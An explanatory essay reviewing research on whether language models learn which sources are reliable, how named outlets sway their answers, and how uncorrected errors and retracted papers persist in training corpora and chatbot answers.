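In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn during training which sources are reliable. They further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing many of the names with random strings. Definitions such as "xyz Cleopatra" linked a string to a person. Separate documents contained questions and answers that referred to the person by the string, such as what xyz did (queen).

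Each definition began with a tag, another random string, which played the part of a source. Call the two main tags A and B. The experiment had two training stages and a test:

1. In the first stage, definitions with tag A always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with tag B never did. If B introduced "abc" as Socrates, the answers about abc fitted somebody else.
2. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new strings, some with tag A and some with tag B. There were no questions about these people, so nothing in this stage showed which tag to believe.
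3. The researchers then asked about the new strings. This time the definitions under both tags were correct.

The model answered more questions correctly about the people introduced with tag A. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repeats. The training loss in the second stage was practically the same for both tags, so the model had learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well, but it used the tag A definitions more when answering questions.

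Other tests used less consistent tags. When each tag's definitions were right half the time, the model treated the tags alike. When A's definitions were right 95% of the time and B's were wrong 95% of the time, the model adopted A's occasional false definitions more than B's occasional true ones. If real training works the same way, a good news agency's rare mistake about a fire could influence a model more than a correct figure from a site that is usually wrong.

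### Why a tag might change what a model learns

The researchers' main explanation concerns gradients. The gradient for a piece of text is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the loss on that text fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for a definition and $g_q$ the gradient for a question about the same person, together with its answer. In the simplest kind of training, a step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

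$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\,(g_d \cdot g_q)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the loss on the question falls, so learning the definition also makes the right answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to predict the definition without getting better at answering the question.

The hypothesis is that the first stage moves the parameters to a place where these gradients line up better for tag A than for tag B. Lining them up for B would have raised the training loss, because every B definition would then have pushed the model towards an answer that the questions contradicted. After the first stage, the researchers measured the gradients for definitions the model had not yet trained on and found that they lined up better under tag A.

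The researchers say they have no conclusive explanation for the alignment. Earlier work suggests that training on small batches of text favours it, and the effect of the tags weakened as the batches got larger. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything else, so this is only weak support. Another possibility is that the model stores A's definitions where it has learned to retrieve information when answering. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations couldn't identify which tag had introduced a string, so the model probably doesn't use the tag when it answers.

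The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. When asked directly for the name, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with tag A, so on that test it seems to have learned to give tag B less weight rather than to give tag A more.

### TechNews and BusinessNews

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with two invented outlets. For each of 60 fictional chatbots, "TechNews" gave one account of what it did and "BusinessNews" gave another. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions with no source, which matched one outlet or the other. The researchers trained the largest GPT-3 model on this text and asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two outlets' accounts.

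When the unattributed text always agreed with TechNews, the model gave TechNews's account 98% of the time. It did so 100% of the time when TechNews was right for 90% of the chatbots, and 92% of the time when TechNews was right for 75%. When both outlets were right equally often, the model followed TechNews 60% of the time, fairly close to an even split. Someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would also side with the more accurate outlet nearly every time.

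The model only had to recall a description. The researchers also tried to get models to behave like the chatbot the better source described, but the early results were inconclusive.

Both experiments are first demonstrations on older models, using small artificial datasets. They show that ordinary next-word training can teach a model to treat sources differently, but not how much this happens in pretraining, where there are millions of sources and most claims are never paired with a clear correct answer.

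Both experiments also define reliability as agreement with other text in the training data. In a real corpus, an agency whose report runs in forty newspapers will agree with forty other documents whether or not the report is true, while a careful local paper that nobody reprints will agree with very few. A model that learned to trust whichever source best predicts the rest of the corpus might therefore trust the most copied one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a related worry, that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could provide enough seemingly consistent support to mislead a model about which sources are reliable. Neither experiment can separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of being copied, because the text that confirmed a source was always correct by design.

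### Invented governments and newspapers

Researchers have done more work on models that are already trained, naming the source in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examined how models treat different kinds of source by attributing claims to invented ones. These included government offices, social media accounts, private individuals, and newspapers with names like "The [place] Herald", where the place was also fictional.

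Each prompt gave a model two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how far its answer moved when they added the sources:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

Here $P(A)$ is the probability of the answer in table A. Subtracting the second term removes any existing leaning towards that answer. They also ran every prompt with the tables in the opposite order.

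Of the 13 open models tested, 11 preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. Governments usually came first. All 13 models preferred a claim with any named source to one with the note "No source available". They also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, even when they had no other information about the source.

Repeating a claim was enough to overturn these preferences. The researchers paired a government office's claim with a conflicting claim from social media accounts, and presented the accounts' claim in three ways.

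| How the prompt presented the social media claim | Average change in preference (percentage points) | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Twice, from two different accounts | 33.9 | Social media |
| Twice, from the same account | 30.0 | Social media |
| Once, with two accounts named as its sources | 6.2 | Government |

In the second row, the models favored one account over the government when that account repeated itself, although the repetition added no evidence. In the third, they did not favor two agreeing accounts over the government when the accounts' shared table appeared only once. So the models responded mainly to how many times the text appeared, and much less to how many sources supported it. The calculation about forty copied reports implies that they should do nearly the opposite. If a search fetches several newspapers' copies of one agency report, the copies could outweigh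 a better source in the same prompt.

Telling the models to judge each source's credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and also instructed it to consider credibility. In prompts that set a government source against a repeated claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

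These experiments used tables with equally plausible details and made the models choose without reasoning first. Most news questions are messier. But because the sources were invented, the models could not have memorised which ones were better.

### The same story under another name

For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content, attached a different real outlet's name to each, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences among outlets and ranked them similarly. The smallest models treated the names more or less alike.

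Preferring one name in this test isn't irrational, because the stories are the same and the model has nothing else to choose by. A second experiment is more informative because the stories differed. The researchers collected articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, which groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Each model picked one of three articles, with the outlets' names either hidden, shown correctly or swapped between articles.

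Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they still chose articles with those outlets' names when the text came from a right-leaning one. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased the preference. Anyone measuring these models' political bias by the articles they chose could therefore mistake a preference for certain outlets for a preference for certain opinions.

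Some of the preferences make sense. In the same kind of test with academic papers, models chose the version from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health and 19% when it was about computer vision. Other preferences seem to be accidents of how the source's name is written. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but only 53% when it gave its X handle, @apfactcheck.

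### Counting "journalistic standards"

Khan and colleagues tested whether these preferences come from how often a model's corpus mentions an outlet alongside words about quality. They counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten public pretraining corpora, and the counts did not match the models' rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often but ranked high.

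A likely reason is that criticism can contain the same words as praise, so an article accusing an outlet of abandoning journalistic standards raises its count just as a compliment would. The result shows that a developer can't predict which outlets a model will trust by counting how often they appear near flattering words. It doesn't show that corpus composition is unimportant, because the researchers tested only one phrase and the companies behind most of these models haven't published their own corpora.

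A model presumably learns an outlet's reputation mostly from what others write about it, such as encyclopedia articles, press criticism and forum arguments. Doubling the share of BBC articles in a corpus would add many reports on elections and football, but few that discuss whether the BBC is reliable. A training mixture that favours established publishers might therefore do little to make a model trust them.

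Training after pretraining also influences which sources a model prefers. Two of the 12 models started from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, but their preferences differed markedly after further training, one at Meta and the other at DeepSeek. Still, models from different companies ranked sources similarly, which suggests a shared cause. Khan and colleagues think it may be the large amount of web text that these companies have in common, but they don't claim to have found the origin of the preferences.

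### Ratings that models give to news outlets

Models usually appear to judge sources better when asked directly which outlets are reliable. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three models classify 2,302 news sites as reliable or unreliable and compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites NewsGuard considered unreliable. They also agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 90% of the sites it placed in its highest and lowest credibility groups.

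The models did worse on the sites in between. GPT-4o mini also classified a third of the sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable as unreliable. All three models were much more likely to make this mistake about right-leaning sites than about centrist or left-leaning ones. The prompts included text from each site's homepage, so the models may have relied partly on tone. A page that repeatedly uses phrases like "deep state" and "natural cures" is fairly easy to classify without any knowledge of the publisher.

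Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed models that can read images screenshots of news articles, changing only the outlet's name at the top, and asked whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source". For the model they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" ranged from 6.32 for The New York Times to −4.59 for the National Enquirer. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" was 99.8% for the Times and 1% for the Enquirer.

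The model's ordering of the outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but there were only eight outlets and the confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 1.00. The most visible mistake was placing the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates higher. The outlet's name also had about 1.8 times as much influence as whether the article was well sourced or full of warning signs. This is less worrying than it sounds because the question asked about the source, and a reader who picked up a badly sourced article in The New York Times might still call the paper trustworthy.

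### How far a source moves an answer

Being able to rate outlets is useful only if the ratings affect what a model believes. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured this for 13 models and 132 news outlets. They chose 22 outlets for each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability, so that they could separate fame from accuracy. For reliability they used the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues published in 2023. A trial went like this:

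1. A model answered a question that had a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973.
2. The researchers told the model that one of the outlets had given a certain figure and asked what it thought now. The figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the correct one.
3. They recorded how far the model's answer had moved.

Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the move had a rank correlation of 0.07 with the outlet's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Both correlations are close enough to zero to suggest that the models mostly ignored who the source was, although the correlation with popularity was about twice as large.

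The correlation may understate the effect of sources, because answers about millions of people move by larger amounts than answers about percentages. The researchers also compared outlets on the same question with the same claimed figure, which avoids this problem. The more reliable outlet moved the answer further in 51% to 52% of comparisons, barely more than chance, so the weak result doesn't seem to come from the choice of statistic.

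The table shows some of the models. "Improvement" is how much closer the claimed figure was to the truth than the model's first answer. The last column shows the share of correct first answers that the model kept when given a wrong figure.

| Model | Correlation of moves with reliability | Correlation of moves with improvement | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
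| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

Newer and larger models were better at resisting wrong figures and moving towards right ones, but no better at using sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can judge whether a number is plausible by reasoning, but can judge an outlet only if it has learned something about it. None of the 13 models was newer than GPT-5, so the test doesn't show how later models behave.

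The researchers assigned the figures to outlets at random, so The New York Times was as likely as a fringe site to be wrong by a factor of three. A model that ignored the outlets therefore lost no accuracy in the test. But a single prompt couldn't show that the assignment was random, and outside the experiment, ignoring the source would make a model less accurate.

A model might also have good reason to doubt a user's account of what a newspaper said. The researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the attribution, or presented the claim to them as a retrieved snippet, and the results were similar.

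### Misjudging an outlet and ignoring one's own judgment

A model can fail this test either because it has wrong information about which outlets are reliable or because it has the right information but doesn't use it. To tell these failures apart, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a different prompt that asked the model to rate the outlet's reliability before giving its new answer.

The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the experts' ratings, so the models had a moderately good idea of which outlets were better. The size of their moves correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, much higher than anything in the main results, but the models were still far from using their ratings consistently. With errors in both the ratings and their use, the moves correlated at only 0.089 with the experts' ratings under this prompt.

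The figure of 0.46 probably overstates how much the models' trust depends on a source's reliability. It comes from a prompt that had just had them consider reliability, which an ordinary question doesn't do. The prompt also seems to have included the claim, so a model may sometimes have rated an outlet low because the outlet's number looked wrong. That number would then explain both the low rating and the small move.

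*The SMeL Test*, by Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), also found that models often fail to apply their own judgments of which sources are reliable. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various publications, from Encyclopedia Britannica to 4chan and a fan fiction site. When asked, every model could correctly identify the better sources. But when the only relevant document was fan fiction or something equally unfit, every model answered from it more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, despite instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and admit ignorance.

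The models performed much better when a good source contradicted the bad one. This suggests that they can detect the difference in quality but have trouble leaving a question unanswered when a source supplies an answer. Models that reasoned step by step before answering did best, apparently because they wrote down a judgment of each source and could then refer to it. Larger models within a family were not reliably better.

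### When the prompt includes a track record

Models can favor the more accurate source when they see each source's track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a log of weekly river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Asked whom they would consult, the models chose the better forecaster at least 96% of the time. They also rated a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more likely to be true, on a 100-point scale, when that villager endorsed it.

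If a forecast is as likely to be true as false and both villagers' records are taken at face value, an endorsement from the villager with the better record should raise its probability to 90%, and one from the other should leave it at 50%. Two of the models came within three points of this 40-point difference, and the other four gave the record less weight.

Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster more on claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. So a general inability to weigh sources probably doesn't explain the models' poor results with real newspapers. They probably did better with the villagers because the log included each villager's accuracy, whereas a model has to work out an outlet's accuracy from scattered remarks in its corpus and then recall it without a reminder.

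### Why the tests disagree

In *Brand-as-Memory*, changing a name moves a model from an almost certain "yes" to an almost certain "no", but in the study of 132 outlets the name hardly matters. Much of this difference comes from what else can influence the answer in each study.

A prompt that asks for a rating asks about little besides the outlet. When a model chooses between two versions of the same story, even a very slight preference for one name can decide the choice every time, so counting how often each name wins doesn't measure how strong the preference is. When a model revises a number, the result also depends on the model's earlier answer, the plausibility of the new figure and any tendency to go along with the user. These other influences could hide a preference that always decides the choice between two versions of a story.

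The choice of outlets matters too. All eight names in *Brand-as-Memory* are famous, so the models had probably seen a lot of text about each. The 132 outlets included many obscure ones, and models learn facts less well when few documents mention them. Models may know the reputations of well-known publishers fairly accurately but know little about the rest. If so, fame matters mainly because it determines whether a model has learned anything about an outlet's accuracy.

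Models' stated preferences can also contradict their choices, so asking a model about sources is a poor substitute for observing how it uses them. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with choices in 195 combinations of model and source type. In 139, asking directly gave a stronger preference in the same direction, but in 38 the preference reversed. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Mini favoured news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but those with more followers when it chose between articles.

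Only the experiments with tags and invented outlets changed a model's training data, so only they show that training text can affect which sources a model trusts. The other experiments changed the prompts given to models that were already trained. They show which associations a model has learned and whether it applies them to a document in its prompt, which matters most for chatbots that search the web. They can't show whether reliable newspapers had more influence on the model during training.

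A language model may have had little chance to learn to weigh claims by their source. Software that extracts the main text of a web page can discard the publisher's name and the web address, and a reprinted agency story may not name the agency. Even when the name survives, knowing a publisher's reputation is a separate ability from discounting its claims during training. A model could learn from its corpus that the National Enquirer is unreliable and still learn the Enquirer's stories as readily as any other publication's.

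## Whether corrections reach corpora and answers

A model that gave most weight to the best publishers would still learn their mistakes unless it also learned their corrections. Whether it learns the news agency's corrected figure for the factory fire depends on where the agency published the correction and what happened to the copies already online.

### How a correction goes missing

Many news sites correct an article by adding a sentence to it. *NewsEdits* (2022), a collection of successive versions of news articles, includes one correction notice stating that an earlier version had "incorrectly referred to 'gargoyles', not 'spires'". A crawler that visited before the notice was added would have saved only the uncorrected version. If it later saved the corrected version too, deduplication might discard that copy.

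Other publishers put the correction in a separate document and leave the original as it was. The European Union issues a corrigendum, which lists changes to a published law, and journals issue retraction notices. These notices make poor training text. Some are so short that C4's rule against documents with fewer than five sentences would remove them. A notice may contain only an instruction to replace one phrase in a certain article with another, which means little without the original, and that may be billions of words away in the corpus. A notice may also have to quote the error, which adds another document containing the wrong phrase to the training data.

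Some newspapers correct an article's text without telling readers. The journalist Craig Silverman called this "scrubbing" in a 2009 book and considered it a cover-up, according to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Dodging the Memory Hole 2016*. He also reported that many papers printed corrections but never put them on their websites. Scrubbing is unfair to readers who saw the error, though a crawler that arrives afterwards saves accurate text. The bigger problem for a corpus is the copies on other sites, whose editors have no correction notice to act on.

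### How far news corrections travel

Newspapers leave many errors uncorrected. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, studied errors in ten American dailies in the 2000s. He wrote for Nieman Lab that 97% of the factual errors reported to these papers went uncorrected. Newspapers may do better now, because editing a web page is easier than printing a notice. But Maier also mentioned surveys in which most American editors and reporters said a correction "always" follows a detected error, so a newsroom's own impression of how often it corrects errors is not very reliable.

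Retractions are easier to study because public databases list them. *We do the best we can with the information we have* (Iwaniec-Thompson, Sormanen and Thelwall, 2026) cites an analysis of news articles about COVID-19 papers that journals later retracted. Only 8% of the articles contained an update about the retraction, and the updates rarely explained in plain language how it affected the story. The paper also cites the case of a study that claimed the drug MDMA damaged primates' brains. About half of the largest American newspapers covered the study, and 46% of those never covered its retraction.

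To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten journalists in Britain and ten in Finland. None had a systematic way of learning that a journal had retracted a paper they had written about. They heard about retractions by luck, through friends, or because of a scandal, and freelancers pointed out that nobody pays them to check old stories. The researchers counted only visible updates, so they would have missed stories that editors quietly amended.

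Corrections also tend to reach fewer people than the errors did. Poynter (2012) describes a tweet in which NBC New York wrongly reported that police had ordered its helicopter away from the Occupy Wall Street protests. NBC's correction spread less widely. That is only one tweet, but research summarised by Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* found that retraction notices for scientific papers also get far less attention than the papers themselves. This matters for corpora because people write web pages about what they have read. If a paper prompts a hundred blog posts and its retraction prompts three, a model trained on those posts will see far more text about the paper than about its retraction.

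Wikipedia's editors do better than newspapers, but they are slow. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined citations that did not mention the cited paper's retraction. Editors had removed 54.9% of them and noted the retraction in another 12.2%, while the remaining 32.9% were still uncorrected when the researchers collected their data. The citations lasted a median of 3.68 years, long enough for crawlers to save the uncorrected article.

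### Corrected errors in four corpora

These studies measure what happens to web pages and readers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched the corpora themselves, using corrections that institutions publish in a structured form: EU corrigenda, retractions listed in the Retraction Watch database, and verified errata to RFCs, the documents that define Internet standards.

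For the laws and standards, he searched for the exact passage the institution had corrected. For science, he matched the titles and years of retracted papers.

| Corpus | What Gracia searched for | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| EurlexResources (EU law) | 2,082 corrected passages | 1,989 still in erroneous form (95.5%) |
| FineWeb-2 (French and Italian web pages) | 1,764 corrected passages of EU law | at least 124 copied with the error (7.0%) |
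| A sample of FineWeb (English web pages) | 2,321 corrected errors in Internet standards | at least 60 copied with the error (2.6%) |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 38,422 retracted papers | about 12,200 present (32%) |

EurlexResources contains EU acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda among the 337,204 documents he checked. Without the corrections, nearly every error was bound to survive, which explains the 95.5%. The EU's website also offers consolidated versions of its acts, which include the corrections, so using those instead might have removed most of these errors at once.

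Many of the errors are trivial. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and excluding it leaves only 20 serious errors. Twenty-one of the 46 were in acts still in force. One was in the French version of a working-time directive, which told employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two.

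Gracia used only corrections that applied to one language version of an act, so the other versions were presumably right from the start. A multilingual model could have seen "two years" in English and German and "one year" in French. It is unclear how much the correct versions help, but these errors are less dangerous than ones that every version shares.

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they don't show that the open web is much better corrected than the legal dataset. In EurlexResources, Gracia tested only passages from acts that were in the corpus. On the web, he divided the number of errors he found by all the corrections he searched for, including those for passages that no website may ever have reproduced. The 7.0% therefore doesn't mean that the other 93% appear in their correct form, since most of them may not appear at all.

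His results for Internet standards suggest that corrected copies are also rare. He found the corrected text for only 2 of the 60 copied errors when he looked at pages crawled after somebody had reported the error. In one case, the erroneous text gives the code for a type of network message as 51 instead of 53, which could cause trouble for a programmer who relied on it. Of the 124 copied errors in EU law, 113 were on sites outside the EU's control, where a corrigendum would not change the text.

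The count of 60 depends on how a correction is dated. Gracia counted pages crawled more than a month after the error was reported. When he used the date of the erratum's last change instead, only 2 of the 60 remained, mostly because many errata got new dates when the RFC Editor moved its records in 2019. But he searched only about 1/150 of the English FineWeb, so the full corpus probably contains more of these errors.

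The finding about retracted papers is the most worrying, because newer quality filters tend to favour scientific papers. Nearly half of the retracted health and biology papers that Gracia searched for were in peS2o. In a sample of 145 of the retracted papers, 79% had no mention of the retraction in the corpus. Gracia searched only for papers retracted before December 2022, and peS2o dates from 2023, so its makers could have checked for retractions.

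A retracted paper isn't always wrong. Of the matched papers, 11% involved plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication, which can leave the findings intact, although duplicates create a false impression of independent evidence. The notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the papers, and fake peer review or "paper mills", which sell fabricated papers, for 22%.

Later papers can also repeat the findings of retracted work. Gracia took a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that other works had cited 212 of them (53%) at least a year after the retraction. The median was one such citation per paper, but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. His attempt to determine how the later papers used the retracted work failed his own accuracy test. Iwaniec-Thompson and colleagues cite better evidence, a 2021 study of biomedicine in which up to almost 95% of citations after a retraction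 did not acknowledge it.

### What models answer about corrected passages

An error in a corpus does harm only if models repeat it. Gracia took 59 serious corrections and asked five models, with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, a question about each, without giving them documents to consult. In 57% of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. Of the other 127 answers, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

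This is weaker evidence than it looks. The questions were few and the answers to each were related, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%, a range that includes the 50% expected from random guessing between the two versions. Most of the erroneous answers also concerned scope, where the two versions differ subtly, and the rate falls to 32% when questions about scope are left out. Gracia asked no comparison questions about passages that had never been corrected, so it is hard to tell whether the models had learned the errors or just knew little about EU law and guessed.

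He then showed the models both passages and asked which one was correct and applied. He presented every pair in both orders.

| What the model saw with the two passages | Answers choosing the corrected one |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 53.4% |
| The name of the act and the place in it | 53.4% |
| The same, plus dates and the labels "original text" and "corrigendum" | 92.9% |

Without labels, the models mostly ignored the content, and the four larger ones picked whichever passage came second in 82% to 95% of cases. With labels, those four chose the corrected passage 99% to 100% of the time, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose it 65% of the time. The labelled test was easy because the label almost states the answer. It shows that larger models can recognize and follow a corrigendum in the prompt, but not whether the same label would work in a training corpus.

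Gracia also tested whether training on a corpus that contains the errors makes a model prefer them. He predicted that a model trained on the legal collection that includes EurlexResources would favour the erroneous wording at least 5 percentage points more often than the general model it started from. The legal model favoured that wording in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody has yet shown that the wrong answers come from these corpora.

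The study also warrants caution because a single AI model, Claude, did all the reading, classifying and judging, and most of the checks on its work were further readings by the same model. A law student reviewed the examples and a few answers, but two other AI systems reviewed the severity ratings in place of the planned lawyer. Six of the study's accuracy checks failed, including the first check of the search behind the 95.5% figure. That search passed only after Gracia changed its rule. Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which sells knowledge tools to businesses and has applied for patents, so he benefits if people worry about uncorrected data.

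To his credit, he wrote down his plans in advance and reports all of these failures. The counts for EU law are probably about right, because they depend on finding exact passages in a dataset that anyone can download. The severity ratings and the 45% are much less certain.

### Whether models know about retractions

Models might do better with famous retractions, which newspapers and blogs discuss at length. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract of each article and asked whether the journal had retracted it.

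GPT OSS 120B classified 29 of the articles (18%) as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B 19 (12%). The models weren't guessing at random, since all three identified the same 14 retractions, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. But they often got the details wrong even when they correctly identified a retraction. Gemma, for example, attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, a reason the journal's notice did not give.

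The low scores may partly reflect the prompt, which told the models to answer "from its title and abstract". Many replies said that the text contained no sign of a retraction, as though the models had searched the text for a notice instead of recalling one from training. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models often store facts they fail to recall when asked directly, so a different question might have elicited more of what they had stored. Whatever the reason, the result for a user is the same if the model doesn't mention the retraction.

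Thelwall also tested for false alarms with 34,070 articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. The models wrongly called a sound article retracted 55 times when given the full text, or in about 0.1% of usable answers, and 28 times when given only the title and abstract. Nearly half of the full-text replies were missing or in the wrong format. Some false alarms included elaborate invented notices. One notice described a sound mathematics paper as plagiarized, with the name of a journal that had not published it and a list of the works it had supposedly copied.

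Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports a much higher rate of false alarms. In a 2025 test, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, mixed with work by other people called J. Boldt. The chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers, and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the other authors' papers as retracted.

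The difference from Thelwall's 0.1% is probably because Metze's list included authors' names, while Thelwall's prompts contained only the articles. The chatbots seem to have learned that Boldt's work is suspect without learning which papers the journals withdrew. Treating all of a scientist's work as suspect can be unhelpful, and unfair to co-authors.

Chatbots with web access should do better. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited retracted papers on record. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. A tool counted as fully correct only if it got all five answers right.

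| Tool | Papers handled fully correctly (of 15) | Papers that appeared in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last three tools are made specifically for researchers, who might reasonably expect them to be the safest. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools use their own databases of papers and don't update them often enough to catch retractions. The scoring was strict, since a tool got no credit for calling a paper "heavily criticized" if it didn't mention the retraction. With only 15 papers, the difference between scores of 8 and 6 means little, but three scores of zero are hard to dismiss.

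A tool can also avoid a retracted paper simply because it didn't find it. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with questions based on 93 retracted articles about stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answers on retracted articles in 74 cases, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question was about, so DeepSeek may have done well mainly because it couldn't find the articles.

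None of these tests covers the leading models of 2026. They suggest some progress since an earlier study by Thelwall and colleagues, in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted or questioned articles 30 times each and mentioned no problem in any of the 6,510 replies. But the improvement could come largely from the questions, because Labenbacher and colleagues asked about retractions and the earlier study didn't.

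### Chatbots before and after a fact-check

Fact-checkers know exactly when their corrections go online, so they can compare language models' answers before and after. From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they checked, once just before publishing an article on it and again afterwards.

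In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models classified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Grok misidentified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and a Gemini model produced a false account of the commentator Katie Hopkins confronting Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

Many of the answers improved after Full Fact published its article. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now gave the right answer, and several answers cited the article. Companies don't retrain their models within days of a fact-check, so the improvement almost certainly came from retrieval.

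Other errors persisted after fact-checks. Two Gemini models kept giving wrong information about AI-generated images of Earth from the Artemis II mission, although a third Gemini model and Grok found and used the fact-check. Grok had also attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check, it dropped the quotation but wrongly stated that he wasn't the mayor.

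OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact used the companies' developer channels, which may behave differently from the apps. OpenAI criticized the prompts for linking to social media posts instead of including the images themselves, which is a fair point because a model that can't open a link can only guess what the picture shows. Google said the Gemini models were out of date. Two of the three were, but the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made several of the errors.

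Google also said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. By then, Full Fact's articles had been online for some time, so the retest doesn't show what Gemini would have told someone on the first day. Full Fact also has an interest in the result, since it is developing a benchmark for such errors and the trial makes fact-checkers look useful. The 39 errors are best read as examples of what can go wrong rather than as an estimate of how often it does.

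### What retrieval repairs and what it leaves wrong

Retrieval helps with recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published in the previous day or so, in six languages. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. When the researchers turned off web search, accuracy fell by 31% to 46%.

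In over 70% of the remaining errors, the chatbot had found the wrong source or no relevant one. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer. All six did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79%, against 89% to 91% for the other languages, apparently because they relied on English pages that reported different details. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

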